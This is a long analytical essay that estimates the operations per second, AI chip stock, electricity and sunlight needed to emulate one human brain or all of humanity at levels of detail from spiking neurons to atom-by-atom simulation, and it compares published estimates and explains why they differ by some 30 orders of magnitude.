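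*Anton 3 Capabilities and Enhanced Sampling* (Mackenzie, Robinson-Mosher and de Waal, 2025) explains that Anton 3 has no FLOP/s rating because its chips contain no floating-point hardware. Adams and colleagues report that each chip has 528 units for calculating forces between pairs of atoms, running at 2.8 billion cycles a second. If each unit handles one pair per cycle, the machine can calculate 7.6×10^14 pairs a second. With two-femtosecond steps, it updates 5.8×10^11 atoms a second, so it can calculate about 1,300 pairs per atom update. At 50 operations per pair, this capacity is 6.5×10^4 operations per update, six or seven times the simple count.

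General-purpose chips leave more of their capacity idle. *Node-Level Performance and Energy Characterization of Flagship Science Applications on SuperMUC-NG* (2026) reports that the widely used program GROMACS updates 4×10^8 atoms a second on one node. If the node's peak is around 10^14 FLOP/s, each update takes up capacity for 2.5×10^5 operations. Simulating one brain would then need hardware with a peak of 2.5×10^46 FLOP/s.

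No number of present-day chips could do this in real time. More chips can handle more atoms, but they can't start a step before the previous one has finished. *LAMMPS-KOKKOS* (2025) found that the largest supercomputers reach about 1,000 steps a second in two standard tests, however many nodes they use. Cerebras, a maker of very large chips, has reported 1.1 million. Real time requires 10^15 steps a second, or one per femtosecond, and a transistor takes roughly a thousand femtoseconds to switch once. The figure of 10^45 is therefore the amount of arithmetic in one second of brain time, regardless of how long the computation takes.

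The number of atoms is a smaller obstacle, though still a huge one. *Extreme-Scale Atomistic Simulation of Real-Temperature Magnetic Skyrmion Dynamics by Coupled Spin-Lattice Modeling* (2026) describes simulations of a magnetic material with 65 million atoms per node on up to 20,480 nodes. The largest therefore had 1.3 trillion atoms, about a hundred-trillionth of the number in a brain. Biological simulations are smaller, and the largest have hundreds of millions of atoms, according to *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell*.

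JCVI-syn3A has about 3 billion atoms. Simulating all of them in real time would take 3×10^28 FLOP/s. This is ten trillion times the peak performance of the hardware that could run the 2026 chemical model of the same cell in real time.

### Broken bonds and quantum states

Even 10^45 FLOP/s would not be enough to simulate the brain's chemistry, because the force calculations that Adams and colleagues describe treat a chemical bond as a spring that never breaks. The simulation would track the position of every atom but include no reactions. The simulated brain could not burn glucose or attach a phosphate group to a protein, which is one of the main ways a synapse changes its strength.

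Some programs allow bonds to break, but they require more computation. One approach uses a neural network trained on quantum-mechanical calculations to predict the forces. *Foundation-Model Supervision of Distilled Potentials for Million-Atom Molecular Dynamics* (2026) counts about 45 million operations per atom per step for one such network simulating water.

Calculating the behaviour of the electrons directly takes far more computation. The team that won the 2024 Gordon Bell Prize for supercomputing needed 3.4 seconds per step to simulate a protein fragment of 1,496 atoms on 1,024 nodes of the Perlmutter supercomputer, according to insideHPC's *Exascale* (2024). At the nodes' combined peak of nearly 10^17 FLOP/s, that is about 2×10^14 operations per atom per step.

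| Method | Operations per atom per step | FLOP/s, one brain | FLOP/s, humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadmap, level 10 | 10^3 per molecule | 10^43 | 8.3×10^52 |
| Unbreakable bonds, simple count | 10^4 | 10^45 | 8.3×10^54 |
| Unbreakable bonds, capacity of Anton 3 | 6.5×10^4 | 6.5×10^45 | 5.4×10^55 |
| Forces from a neural network | 4.5×10^7 | 4.5×10^48 | 3.7×10^58 |
| Quantum chemistry, peak of the hardware | 2×10^14 | 2×10^55 | 1.7×10^65 |

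The last row is optimistic because it assumes that the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of atoms. Some approximations make this possible. *Extreme-Scale Linear-Scaling Kohn-Sham DFT at 100 Million Atoms* (2026) used one to model the electrons of 105 million atoms in a solid.

These methods are approximations, so they do not give a figure for the roadmap's level 11, which would track the quantum states. A quantum bit can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and describing n linked quantum bits exactly takes 2^n numbers. Describing 300 would take more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe.

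Sandberg and Bostrom consider a brain in which each of 10^16 microtubules, the protein tubes that help give cells their shape, stores one quantum bit. An ordinary computer would then need 2^(10^16) bits of memory. That number has about three quadrillion digits, and multiplying it by the world's population adds ten more. A quantum computer might be able to run the emulation, but there is no fixed conversion between quantum operations and floating-point operations, so the roadmap gives no FLOP/s figure for level 11.

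It also seems unlikely that anyone would need one. By the estimates that Sandberg and Bostrom cite, linked quantum states in microtubules and in the charged atoms of a spike break down within 10^-13 seconds, about ten orders of magnitude too fast to affect normal neural activity. Supporters of quantum theories of the mind answer that some mechanism might protect these states for longer, but there is no evidence that the brain has one.

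### Proteins and microtubules as computers

Two well-known molecular-level estimates in the roadmap's appendix are much lower than 10^43 because they are based on counting molecules as parts of a computer instead of simulating their motion.

The philosopher Paul Thagard argued in 2002 that the brain has more computing elements than it has neurons, possibly as many as it has protein molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom list his proposal as 10^17 proteins and 10^23 FLOP/s, which implies a million operations per second for each protein. Emulating every living human at this rate would take 8.3×10^32 FLOP/s.

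The argument that computation may happen inside cells is reasonable, but Thagard's figure of 10^23 operations per second is not a good measure of how much. It seems to assume too few proteins and too many operations for each. With as many proteins per cubic micrometre as JCVI-syn3A, a brain would have about 3×10^21 of them, nearly 30,000 times Thagard's number. But a million operations per second is far too many for most proteins. The brain's energy supply would allow each of the 3×10^21 proteins to use one molecule of ATP about every 15 seconds, and many proteins are structural parts that don't process signals in any obvious way.

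The physicist Jack Tuszynski's 2006 estimate is for microtubules. Their building blocks are pairs of proteins that can take different shapes. If each pair stores one bit and can switch every nanosecond, the calculation is

10^19 bytes × 10^9 switches per second = 10^28 FLOP/s,

or 8.3×10^37 for humanity. The roadmap's appendix gives the memory as 8×10^19 bits. Counting each bit as a separate switch would raise the result to 8×10^28.

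The estimate shows how fast microtubules could compute if every pair were a working switch, but provides no evidence that they are. If each switching operation erased a bit, 10^28 operations a second would release at least 30 megawatts of heat, while the brain runs on 20 watts. Reversible switching could avoid that limit in principle. Sandberg and Bostrom make the simpler objection that with so much computing power below the level of the neuron, there would seem to be no need for a large brain, whose neurons take a lot of energy to maintain. Microtubules also occur in other types of cell, so the same reasoning would imply that organs such as the liver have a lot of computing power.

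### How much molecular detail does a brain need?

The strongest reason to include molecules is that synapses are very small. Many sit on dendritic spines of around 0.1 cubic micrometres. At a typical resting concentration, a spine that size contains about six free calcium ions, and calcium influences whether the synapse grows stronger. Sandberg and Bostrom note that single random encounters between molecules can determine whether a chain of reactions starts or a gene switches on. A model that tracks only averages would miss these events.

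This is a good argument for counting molecules and drawing random numbers, as Thornburg and colleagues did for the bacterium's genes. But an emulation only needs to get the probabilities of such events right, so the argument doesn't show that a model has to follow atoms.

People sometimes cite memory storage as another reason to model the brain's molecules. A synapse may store its strength in the states of its proteins, and a model that leaves them out could forget too quickly or learn the wrong things. But cells replace most of these proteins within days or weeks, while memories can last for decades. Whatever stores a memory must survive the replacement of its parts, which suggests a stable pattern that a model could represent with far fewer variables than there are atoms. People have also recovered with their identities intact after cold-water near-drownings in which their brain activity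 stopped for a time. Long-term memories therefore don't seem to depend on continuous brain activity, let alone the exact motion of the brain's molecules.

Leaving out neuromodulators is a more serious gap in models that include only neurons and synapses. Neuromodulators affect mood, learning and perception, and Sandberg and Bostrom think modelling all their interactions is "probably crucial". In 2008, researchers knew of more than 200, and Sandberg and Bostrom expected about 50 more chemical messengers to be discovered. Some of these substances spread beyond the synapse that releases them. In simulations, dopamine from a single release was detectable up to 20 micrometres away and fell by half in 100 milliseconds.

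Averages should work well here, and they are cheap. Suppose a program divides the brain into cubes 10 micrometres wide, tracks 200 substances in each and updates them 100 times a second, at ten operations per update. The calculation is

1.2×10^12 cubes × 200 × 100 × 10 = 2.4×10^17 FLOP/s,

or 2.0×10^27 for humanity. That is about half the figure for a spiking model with five compartments per neuron. Finer grids quickly become expensive, because smaller cubes also need shorter time steps. With cubes one micrometre wide, there are a thousand times as many cubes and a hundred times as many updates, so the total rises to 2.4×10^22 FLOP/s for a brain and 2.0×10^32 for humanity.

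A similar calculation applies to glial cells. Calcium waves spread through networks of these cells and can excite or inhibit nearby neurons, but over seconds instead of milliseconds. If each of 86 billion glial cells had 100 compartments with 100 chemicals each, updating them ten times a second would take about 9×10^16 FLOP/s per brain, or 7×10^26 for humanity. Sandberg and Bostrom consider it only "possible" that an emulation would need glial cells, and "very unlikely" that it would need quantum computation.

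Simulating the chemistry of learning would take more computing power because it has to run in every synapse. With 200 chemicals, 1,000 updates a second and ten operations per update, each synapse requires 2×10^6 FLOP/s. A brain with 10^14 to 10^15 synapses therefore requires 2×10^20 to 2×10^21 FLOP/s, and humanity requires 1.7×10^30 to 1.7×10^31. The roadmap's estimate of 10^25 for level 6 is higher mainly because it also includes the chemistry outside synapses, with 100 times as many operations per update and ten times as many updates.

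But a list of 200 chemicals may be too short. A protein with ten places for a phosphate group can be in 1,024 different states, and each state may react differently. Simulating proteins individually can then take less computation than tracking every possible state. A spine would have about 230,000 proteins at the density found in JCVI-syn3A. Updating each protein 1,000 times a second would take 2×10^23 to 2×10^24 FLOP/s per brain and 2×10^33 to 2×10^34 FLOP/s for humanity.

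Molecular dynamics could still help build such a model. Thornburg and colleagues used their computationally intensive spatial simulations to set the reaction rates in a well-mixed simulation that needed less computation, which they then ran for a full cell cycle. Similarly, researchers could simulate one ion channel atom by atom, measure how often it opens, and use that rate for every channel of the same type. The detailed simulation would run once per type of molecule, before the emulation started, so it would not add to the FLOP/s needed to emulate 8.3 billion people.

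## What the totals would take in chips, electricity and sunlight

In theory, all the AI chips sold by mid-2026 could emulate about 60 million people at 10^15 FLOP/s each, 60,000 at 10^18, or six at 10^22. With chips as efficient as today's, emulating all 8.3 billion people would take 42 percent of the world's energy use at 10^15 FLOP/s each, and 480 times the sunlight that reaches Earth at 10^22.

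### The world's stock of AI chips

Epoch AI, a research group, measures the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak 8-bit speed of an Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts Google's TPUv7 as 2.3 H100-equivalents. Based on the rating in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, an H100 can perform about 2×10^15 8-bit operations per second.

Chip designers had sold about 12 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025 and 20 million by the end of that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The stock grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, whose title refers to growth in how fast the chips can run AI agents. Multiplying the mid-2025 total by 2.6 gives about 31 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, with a combined peak of 6×10^22 operations per second. Chips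 take a few months to install, so perhaps 20 to 25 million were in use.

The total could be somewhat higher. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) gives a combined 12 million H100-equivalents for more than 60 large sites, or 27 percent of the world's deployed AI computing power, which implies 44 million worldwide. Some of the sites were still under construction, which may explain part of the difference between the two totals.

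The table uses the lower total. The last column gives the years of 2.6-fold growth, starting in mid-2026, before the chips could run everyone.

| FLOP/s, one brain | People the chips could run | FLOP/s, humanity | Years of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 60 million | 8.3×10^24 | 5 |
| 10^18 | 60,000 | 8.3×10^27 | 12 |
| 10^22 | 6 | 8.3×10^31 | 22 |
| 10^25 | less than one | 8.3×10^34 | 29 |
| 10^30 | less than one | 8.3×10^39 | 41 |
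| 10^43 | less than one | 8.3×10^52 | 73 |

The first row is Carlsmith's best guess. The others are the roadmap's printed figures for spiking neurons, compartments, metabolites, the positions of protein complexes, and single molecules.

These numbers overstate what the chips could do, because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, and an 8-bit number has only 256 possible values. That may be enough for the strength of a synapse, but a neuron's voltage changes by tiny amounts at each step. If 256 values have to cover 100 millivolts, any change smaller than about 0.2 millivolts rounds to zero. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, an H100's peak is about 6.7×10^13 FLOP/s, a thirtieth of its 8-bit speed, so the same chips could emulate about 2 million people at 10^15 FLOP/s each. If the program used only 1 percent of peak performance, as large spiking models do, they could emulate only 20,000.

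Memory is a tighter limit than arithmetic. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, and newer chips have roughly the same amount per H100-equivalent, so the whole stock has about 2.5×10^18 bytes. At 800 terabytes for one person's synapses, the chips could hold about 3,000 people, however little arithmetic each person needed. If memory also grew 2.6-fold a year, making room for everyone would take more than 15 years, three times as long as the table shows for arithmetic at 10^15.

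### Why the growth can't simply continue

If the world's computing power kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would reach the largest total, 8.3×10^52 FLOP/s, in about 73 years, around the end of this century. At 3.3-fold a year, an older Epoch AI estimate of growth since 2022, it would still take 58 years. But growth has already slowed. According to Epoch AI, the computing power sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023.

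Money is the nearest obstacle. Emulating everyone at 10^15 FLOP/s per person would take 4.2 billion H100s, or one for every two people. At $25,000 each, the chips would cost about $100 trillion, close to a year of world output, not including servers and buildings. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world output.

A dollar buys about 30 percent more computing power each year, so spending must double annually for total computing power to grow 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, spending would reach about a third of today's world output in five years and exceed all of it in seven. Epoch AI thinks that more than doubling spending every year would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

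Suppose instead that spending stayed at its level in the year to mid-2026, when companies added about 19 million H100-equivalents, and that chips kept improving by 30 percent a year. The stock would then take about 15 years to reach Carlsmith's total, rather than five, and about 41 years to reach the total for 10^18, rather than 12, even if no chip ever wore out.

Manufacturing is another constraint. Nearly all advanced AI chips come from one company, TSMC, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Three companies make most of the fast memory, and only ASML makes the machines that etch the finest features. To make more chips, all of these companies have to expand together. Chips also gained speed by switching from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit or 4-bit ones, but there is little or no room left to shrink the numbers further.

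Electricity may also run short. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) cites the International Energy Agency's projection that all the world's data centres will use an average of 110 gigawatts in 2030. To emulate everyone at 10^15 FLOP/s each on that much power, chips would have to perform 7.5×10^13 operations per joule, about 75 times as many as today's chips do.

### From operations to watts

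The power needed, in watts, is the total operations per second for all of humanity divided by the number of operations a chip performs per joule. Sharma uses 10^12 operations per joule for AI computing in 2026. This is below the peak values Nvidia advertises, because in practice some energy goes to moving data, cooling and idle time.

Epoch AI's data can be used to check the figure of 10^12 operations per joule. All the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, including servers, networks and cooling, according to Epoch AI. They are equivalent to 20 million H100s, which works out to 1.3×10^12 operations per joule. This assumes 8-bit arithmetic at full speed, so 10^12 is probably somewhat optimistic for a working emulation. The supercomputer El Capitan, which uses 64-bit numbers, performs only 5.9×10^10 operations per joule.

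For scale, the world used energy at an average rate of about 2.0×10^13 watts in 2024, counting all fuels as well as electricity. The Sun emits 3.8×10^26 watts, of which Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion, or 1.7×10^17 watts. Sharma uses 4×10^37 watts for the light of a whole galaxy.

| FLOP/s, one brain | Power, one person | Power, humanity (watts) | Equivalent for humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
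| 10^15 | 1 kilowatt | 8.3×10^12 | 42% of world energy use |
| 10^18 | 1 megawatt | 8.3×10^15 | 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth |
| 10^22 | 10 gigawatts | 8.3×10^19 | 480 times the sunlight reaching Earth |
| 10^25 | 10 terawatts | 8.3×10^22 | 0.02% of the Sun's output |
| 10^30 | 10^18 watts | 8.3×10^27 | 22 Suns |
| 10^43 | 10^31 watts | 8.3×10^40 | 2,000 galaxies |

At 10^15 FLOP/s, emulating each person would take a kilowatt, which is 50 times what a brain uses but less than half of current world energy use per person, 2.4 kilowatts. The total of 8.3 terawatts is more than twice the electricity the world generates. Solar panels covering an area about the size of the United Kingdom could supply it, assuming that half the incoming sunlight reaches the ground and that the panels turn a fifth of that into electricity.

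On the same assumptions, solar panels for the 10^18 row would cover nearly half of Earth's surface, more than all its land. Nuclear power would avoid the need for panels, but using 8.3×10^15 watts would add an average of 16 watts of heat per square metre of Earth's surface, about four times the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Space is the obvious place for the computers in this row and every row below it.

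A tenfold difference in efficiency can matter a lot near the top of the table but hardly matters near the bottom. At El Capitan's efficiency, Carlsmith's total would take seven times the world's energy use. At 10^43 FLOP/s, a single person would need the output of 26,000 Suns. The 73 years of growth given for this estimate in the earlier table are impossible, because our galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across and nobody could collect its light that quickly. One person's emulation also couldn't run in real time on computers scattered among thousands of stars, since a signal between neighbouring stars typically takes years.

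### Hardware a thousand or a hundred thousand times more efficient

The next table repeats the calculation for chips that perform 10^15 and 10^17 operations per joule.

| FLOP/s, one brain | 1,000 times more efficient | 100,000 times more efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 8.3 gigawatts | 83 megawatts |
| 10^18 | 42% of world energy use | 0.4% of world energy use |
| 10^22 | 48% of the sunlight reaching Earth | 0.5% of the sunlight reaching Earth |
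| 10^25 | 480 times the sunlight reaching Earth | 5 times the sunlight reaching Earth |
| 10^30 | 2% of the Sun's output | 0.02% of the Sun's output |
| 10^43 | 2 galaxies | 2% of a galaxy |

A thousandfold improvement in operations per joule would change the category of three rows. Spiking models of everyone (10^18) would fit within present energy use, compartment models (10^22) within the sunlight that reaches Earth, and the models at 10^30 within the output of one Sun. Another factor of 100 would change only the category of the molecular model, which would then need less than the output of one galaxy. Even with both improvements, at 10^17 operations per joule, the models at 10^25 would need more power than Earth receives in sunlight, and the compartment models would need about 40 times the energy the world uses now.

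A thousandfold improvement in computation per watt would take 21 to 27 years at the present pace, and a hundred-thousandfold improvement 34 to 45. These are ranges because Epoch AI gives two inconsistent figures for the pace. One is roughly 40 percent a year, which means doubling in about two years, and the other is a doubling every 2.7 years. Epoch AI's own example fits the slower rate better, since Nvidia's B200 of 2024 performs about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020.

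Models limited by memory access may improve even more slowly. Sharma reports that Nvidia's 2026 Rubin chips can read about 22 terabytes a second from memory, compared with 8 for the B200. But they use around twice as much power, so they can read only 20 to 50 percent more bytes per joule.

No known physical law rules out the hundred-thousandfold improvement. At room temperature, the Landauer limit would allow a chip performing 10^17 operations per joule to erase about 3,500 bits per operation. The brain is a more practical comparison. If it does the equivalent of 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s on 20 watts, it achieves 5×10^13 to 5×10^15 operations per joule. The thousandfold better chip falls within that range, while the hundred-thousandfold better one would be 20 to 2,000 times as efficient as a brain.

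Estimates of what very large computers could do often assume hardware far more efficient than today's without saying so. The planet-sized computer in Bostrom's argument performs 10^42 operations per second, which at today's efficiency would take the power output of about 2,600 Suns.

### Brain-equivalents and digital minds

Sharma's paper starts from available energy and works towards a number of brains. In 1964, the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev classified civilisations by whether they command the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. Sharma calculates how much computing each could support:

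operations per second = share of energy spent on computing × total power × operations per joule.

Dividing computing power by 10^16 FLOP/s gives a number of "brain-equivalents". Sharma chose 10^16 as the middle of a range from 10^15 to 10^17 and uses it to measure computing power. Sharma explicitly does not claim that this much computing would reproduce a human mind.

If the world used all its energy for computing, it could run 2×10^25 FLOP/s, or 2 billion brain-equivalents, enough for only a quarter of the people alive. Running everyone at 10^16 FLOP/s each would take 83 terawatts, four times the world's energy use. Sharma concludes that today's energy supply could support far more machine cognition than humanity uses. That is true relative to the AI computing in operation in 2024, which Sharma puts at around a million brain-equivalents.

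Sharma calculates that the energy a planet receives from its star, which the paper puts at 10^16 watts, would support 10^12 brain-equivalents, or about 120 for every living person. Earth actually receives 17 times as much energy, so using all its sunlight would support about 2,000 per person. The energy of a star would support 3.8×10^22 brain-equivalents in total, and that of a galaxy 4×10^33.

Sharma also calculates the energy needed to provide one brain-equivalent for each of 10 billion people in 2035. It would be half of today's energy use if chips were 10 times more efficient than in 2026, 5 percent if they were 100 times more efficient, and 0.5 percent if they were 1,000 times more efficient. At the rates Epoch AI gives, chips would become about 10 to 20 times more efficient in nine years, so only the first scenario is close to the current trend.

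Sharma argues from these results that physical capacity does not limit machine cognition, and that the more important question is who gets access to it. For emulation, that conclusion depends heavily on the figure of 10^16 FLOP/s per brain. All the energy the world now uses would power emulations of 20 million people if a brain needs 10^18 FLOP/s, or 2,000 people if it needs 10^22.

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) estimates how many AI systems might soon exist that people would have some reason to consider morally important. Shiller, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, counts systems that have at least some of a set of observable traits, such as stable goals, a coherent personality, general intelligence, and the abilities to learn and to act in an environment. Many would be virtual friends, personal assistants or characters in computer games, and none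 would have to copy a human brain.

Shiller estimates the number of digital minds in two ways. The first is to predict how many people will adopt each possible use. The second is to project the production and efficiency of AI chips, assume that some share of them will run digital minds, and convert that share into a number of minds. Together, the two approaches suggest hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and perhaps billions by 2050, with a 95 percent confidence interval spanning several orders of magnitude. Shiller expects demand to limit the number more than computing power does.

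At 10^15 FLOP/s per mind, that looks reasonable. The chips sold by mid-2026 have enough peak capacity for 60 million such minds, and two more years of 2.6-fold growth would raise this to about 400 million. But the conclusion doesn't apply to emulated people, because Shiller counts minds by the roles they play for users. One AI model running on one group of chips could play a hundred virtual friends and count as a hundred minds. It needs only one set of parameters for all of them and uses computing power only when someone is talking to it. A hundred emulated people would run day and night, and each would need their own synapses. At 800 terabytes per person, all hundred people's synapses would fill the fast memory of a million H100s.

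## Which assumptions account for the spread

Carlsmith's lowest figure for one brain is 10^13 FLOP/s and the roadmap's highest is 10^43, a gap of 30 orders of magnitude. Simulating individual atoms, at 10^45, would add two more. The number of parts in the model and how often the program updates each one account for 27 of the 30, and both depend mainly on the level of detail. The number of people adds almost nothing to the spread.

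### The estimates side by side

The table lists the main estimates roughly in order of size.

| Method | Level of detail | What was measured or assumed | FLOP/s, one brain | FLOP/s, humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes at synapses (Carlsmith) | Signals between cells | Synapse counts and firing rates estimated, operations per spike assumed | 10^13 to 10^17 | 8.3×10^22 to 8.3×10^26 |
| Retina, scaled by volume (Moravec) | Groups of about 1,000 neurons | Cost of vision programs known, similarity of retina and brain assumed | 10^14 | 8.3×10^23 |
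| Digital Brain, arithmetic only | Point neurons | Size of the model known, operations estimated | 7×10^14 to 7×10^15 | 5.6×10^24 to 5.6×10^25 |
| Connections times calculations (Kurzweil) | Neurons and connections | All inputs assumed | 2×10^16 | 1.7×10^26 |
| Roadmap, level 4 | Spiking neurons | All inputs assumed | 10^18 | 8.3×10^27 |
| Small networks in place of neurons | Effects of a neuron's branches | Accuracy measured on one model neuron, then applied to all neurons | 1.4×10^18 to 9.1×10^18 | 1.1×10^28 to 7.6×10^28 |
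| Digital Brain, peak of the hardware | Point neurons | Running time measured, perfect scaling assumed | 8.2×10^18 | 6.8×10^28 |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, scaled up | Hundreds of compartments per neuron | Running time measured, operations estimated | 4.2×10^20 to 2.2×10^21 | 3.5×10^30 to 1.9×10^31 |
| Energy ceiling | Any | Brain's power measured, one erased bit per operation assumed | At most 7×10^21 | At most 5.8×10^31 |
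| Roadmap, level 5 | 10,000 compartments per neuron | All inputs assumed | 10^22 | 8.3×10^31 |
| Roadmap, level 6 | Chemical concentrations | All inputs assumed | 10^25 | 8.3×10^34 |
| Simulated bacterium, scaled by volume | Reactions and positions of molecules | Running time measured, similarity of bacterium and brain assumed | 1.1×10^32 | 9.5×10^41 |
| Roadmap, level 10 | Single molecules | All inputs assumed | 10^43 | 8.3×10^52 |
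| Molecular dynamics | Single atoms | Operations counted, number of atoms estimated | 10^45 | 8.3×10^54 |

CerebroSim is missing because Feng and colleagues do not report how much brain time their simulation covered.

The third column lists measurements of the computing resources needed to run a model or the energy a brain uses. Nobody has measured whether any of these models would reproduce a person, so a well-measured figure can still be the wrong one to multiply by 8.3 billion. The bacterium's running time is better documented than most inputs in the table, but it is of little use for estimating a brain's requirements unless a brain needs to be simulated in the same way.

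The two rows for the Digital Brain differ in whether the estimate is based on arithmetic or on the capacity of the chips. This choice accounts for only three or four of the 30 orders of magnitude.

### Elements, updates and operations

Nearly all the calculated figures come from multiplying the number of elements by updates per second and operations per update. Multiplying numbers adds their orders of magnitude, so the gap between any two of these estimates can be divided exactly among the three factors.

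| Factor | Lowest estimate | Roadmap, level 6 | Roadmap, level 10 | Orders added, lowest to level 6 | Orders added, lowest to level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elements | 10^14 synapses | 10^18 concentrations | 10^25 molecules | 4 | 11 |
| Updates per second | 0.1 | 10^4 | 10^15 | 5 | 16 |
| Operations per update | 1 | 10^3 | 10^3 | 3 | 3 |
| FLOP/s, one brain | 10^13 | 10^25 | 10^43 | 12 | 30 |

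The update rate is the largest factor in both comparisons. In the lowest estimate, a synapse is updated only when a spike arrives, which happens once every ten seconds on average. At level 6, the program recalculates every concentration 10,000 times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived. Updating the slower chemicals less often could avoid much of this computation.

The update rate makes an even bigger difference between the lowest estimate and the roadmap's figure for spiking neurons (Level 4). Level 4 has 10^15 connections, and its total of 10^18 implies one operation per connection every millisecond. The two estimates use the same number of operations per update but differ by five orders of magnitude. The number of connections accounts for one of these and the update rate for the other four, a factor of 10,000.

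At finer levels, the number of elements and the update rate are hard to separate because smaller parts usually change faster. In the grid for neuromodulators, for example, the single decision to make the cubes ten times narrower added three orders of magnitude to the number of elements and two to the update rate.

The number of operations per update contributes only three orders of magnitude of the spread, partly because Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 1,000 operations at every level from 5 to 10. With the quantum-chemistry method that needs 2×10^14 operations per atom per step, it would contribute 14 orders, almost as many as the update rate does.

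Omitting a level can make the spread of estimates look much smaller. Zanichelli and colleagues give the roadmap's range as 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, or 15 orders of magnitude, but that range stops at level 9. Level 10 alone adds another 13 orders of magnitude.

Sharma gives a still narrower range, 10^15 to 10^17, and calls one order of magnitude in either direction "irreducible" uncertainty. Sharma counts neural events as operations, which largely determines the level of detail before the uncertainty is calculated. The paper cites the roadmap as one source for the range, but only one of the roadmap's eight estimates, the one for level 3, falls inside it.

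Even at a fixed level, the inputs leave room for disagreement. Three older estimates in the roadmap's appendix all multiply neurons by synapses by a rate:

- Freitas: 10^10 neurons × 1,000 synapses × 10 a second = 10^14;
- Dix: 10^10 × 10,000 × 100 = 10^16;
- Malickas: 10^11 × 100 to 10,000 × 100 to 1,000 = 10^15 to 10^18.

Together they span four orders of magnitude, the same as Carlsmith's range. Several of them fall near 10^16, but this is weak evidence that 10^16 is right because they share a method. A fourth estimate in the appendix, by Seitz, assumes at least 50 billion neurons with 20,000 synapses each, firing 40 times a second. It gives only 2×10^12 synaptic operations per second, which is the number of spikes the neurons send. Including the synapses would make it up to 20,000 times larger.

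### Why billions of brains don't average out the error

Raising the population from 8 to 10 billion adds 0.1 of an order of magnitude to the total. Emulating all 100 billion people in Bostrom's count of everyone who has ever lived would add only 1.1 orders of magnitude.

Differences between individuals cancel out in a large population. The usual figure of 86 billion neurons comes from four brains, whose counts had a standard deviation of about 9 percent. If people vary that much, the average over 8.3 billion of them differs from the true mean by about one part in a million, because random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of people.

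The estimate of the mean number of neurons in a human brain comes from four brains, and could easily be off by 15 percent either way. If the true mean is 15 percent higher than the estimate, the true total for all 8.3 billion people is also 15 percent higher, because the size of the population doesn't change the percentage error.

The same is true of assumptions about how brains work. If a synapse needs 100 operations per spike and a modeller allows one, the estimate is wrong by the same factor for everyone. People's brains presumably work on the same principles, so if emulating one person requires simulating chemistry, emulating anyone does. The uncertainty in the total is therefore 30 orders of magnitude, the same as for a single brain.

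### Evidence about the necessary level

Sandberg's 2014 Monte Carlo model assigned probabilities to the roadmap's levels of detail. In each of 100,000 runs, it randomly drew a level, a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, a future path for computer prices, and dates for the necessary advances in brain scanning and neuroscience. The emulation arrived when the last requirement was met.

Among the runs that succeeded, half did so before 2064. Computing power was the last requirement to be met in 56 percent, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. These results depend heavily on the assumed path of computer prices. With a different set of historical data, the share of runs that never had enough computing power rose from 20 to 51 percent. With steady exponential growth instead of a curve that levels off, the median date moved to 2115.

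The range of assumed prices is also implausibly wide. By 2100, the 90 percent interval for what one dollar buys runs from about 10^15 to 3×10^52 operations per second. That is 37 orders of magnitude, more than the full range of the roadmap's levels. The upper end is 60 times the physical limit Lloyd calculated for a one-kilogram computer.

The distribution over levels, which Sandberg based on the 2007 workshop's poll, is much narrower. If it is a bell curve centred on level 5 with a standard deviation of one level, rounded to the nearest level, levels 4 to 6 together have a probability of 87 percent. Level 10 has a probability of about three in a million, so the 100,000 runs probably never included it. Sandberg calls the inputs "the author's own guesses". The model can show what those guesses imply, but it provides no new evidence about which level is enough.

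An emulation of a particular person has to keep that person's memories, so it matters where the brain stores them. The leading theory is that it stores them in the strengths of synapses. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* lists several findings that support this theory, including changes to synapses in the sea slug *Aplysia* after it forms a memory, and stronger synapses in a mouse's amygdala after it learns to fear a sound. *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019) found that the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses, but that conclusive evidence was still missing.

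Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists, of whom 70.5 percent agreed that long-term memories consist primarily of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular or subcellular details. That seems to favour the models that need less computing power.

Answers to another question in the same survey seem to support the higher estimates. Most respondents said that reading a memory from a motionless brain would require measuring the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules. Most considered only atomic and smaller details unnecessary. If a simulation had to include the details respondents thought necessary, the answer to the earlier question suggests something like level 4, at 10^18 FLOP/s, and the answer to this one suggests something like level 9, at 10^30 FLOP/s.

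The two answers are compatible, because measuring a molecule and simulating it are different tasks. A scan might have to count the receptors at a synapse to determine its strength. The emulation could then store that strength as one number without simulating the receptors. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment by Holler and colleagues that supports this kind of shortcut. In part of the mouse cortex, the size of a synapse reliably predicted its strength.

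Forming new memories may require more chemistry than keeping old ones. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues explain that temporarily blocking protein production during or soon after training disrupts a memory, but blocking it six or more days later has no effect on recall. A model with fixed synaptic strengths might therefore preserve a person's existing memories with little computation, while a model that lets the person keep learning needs some substitute for the chemistry.

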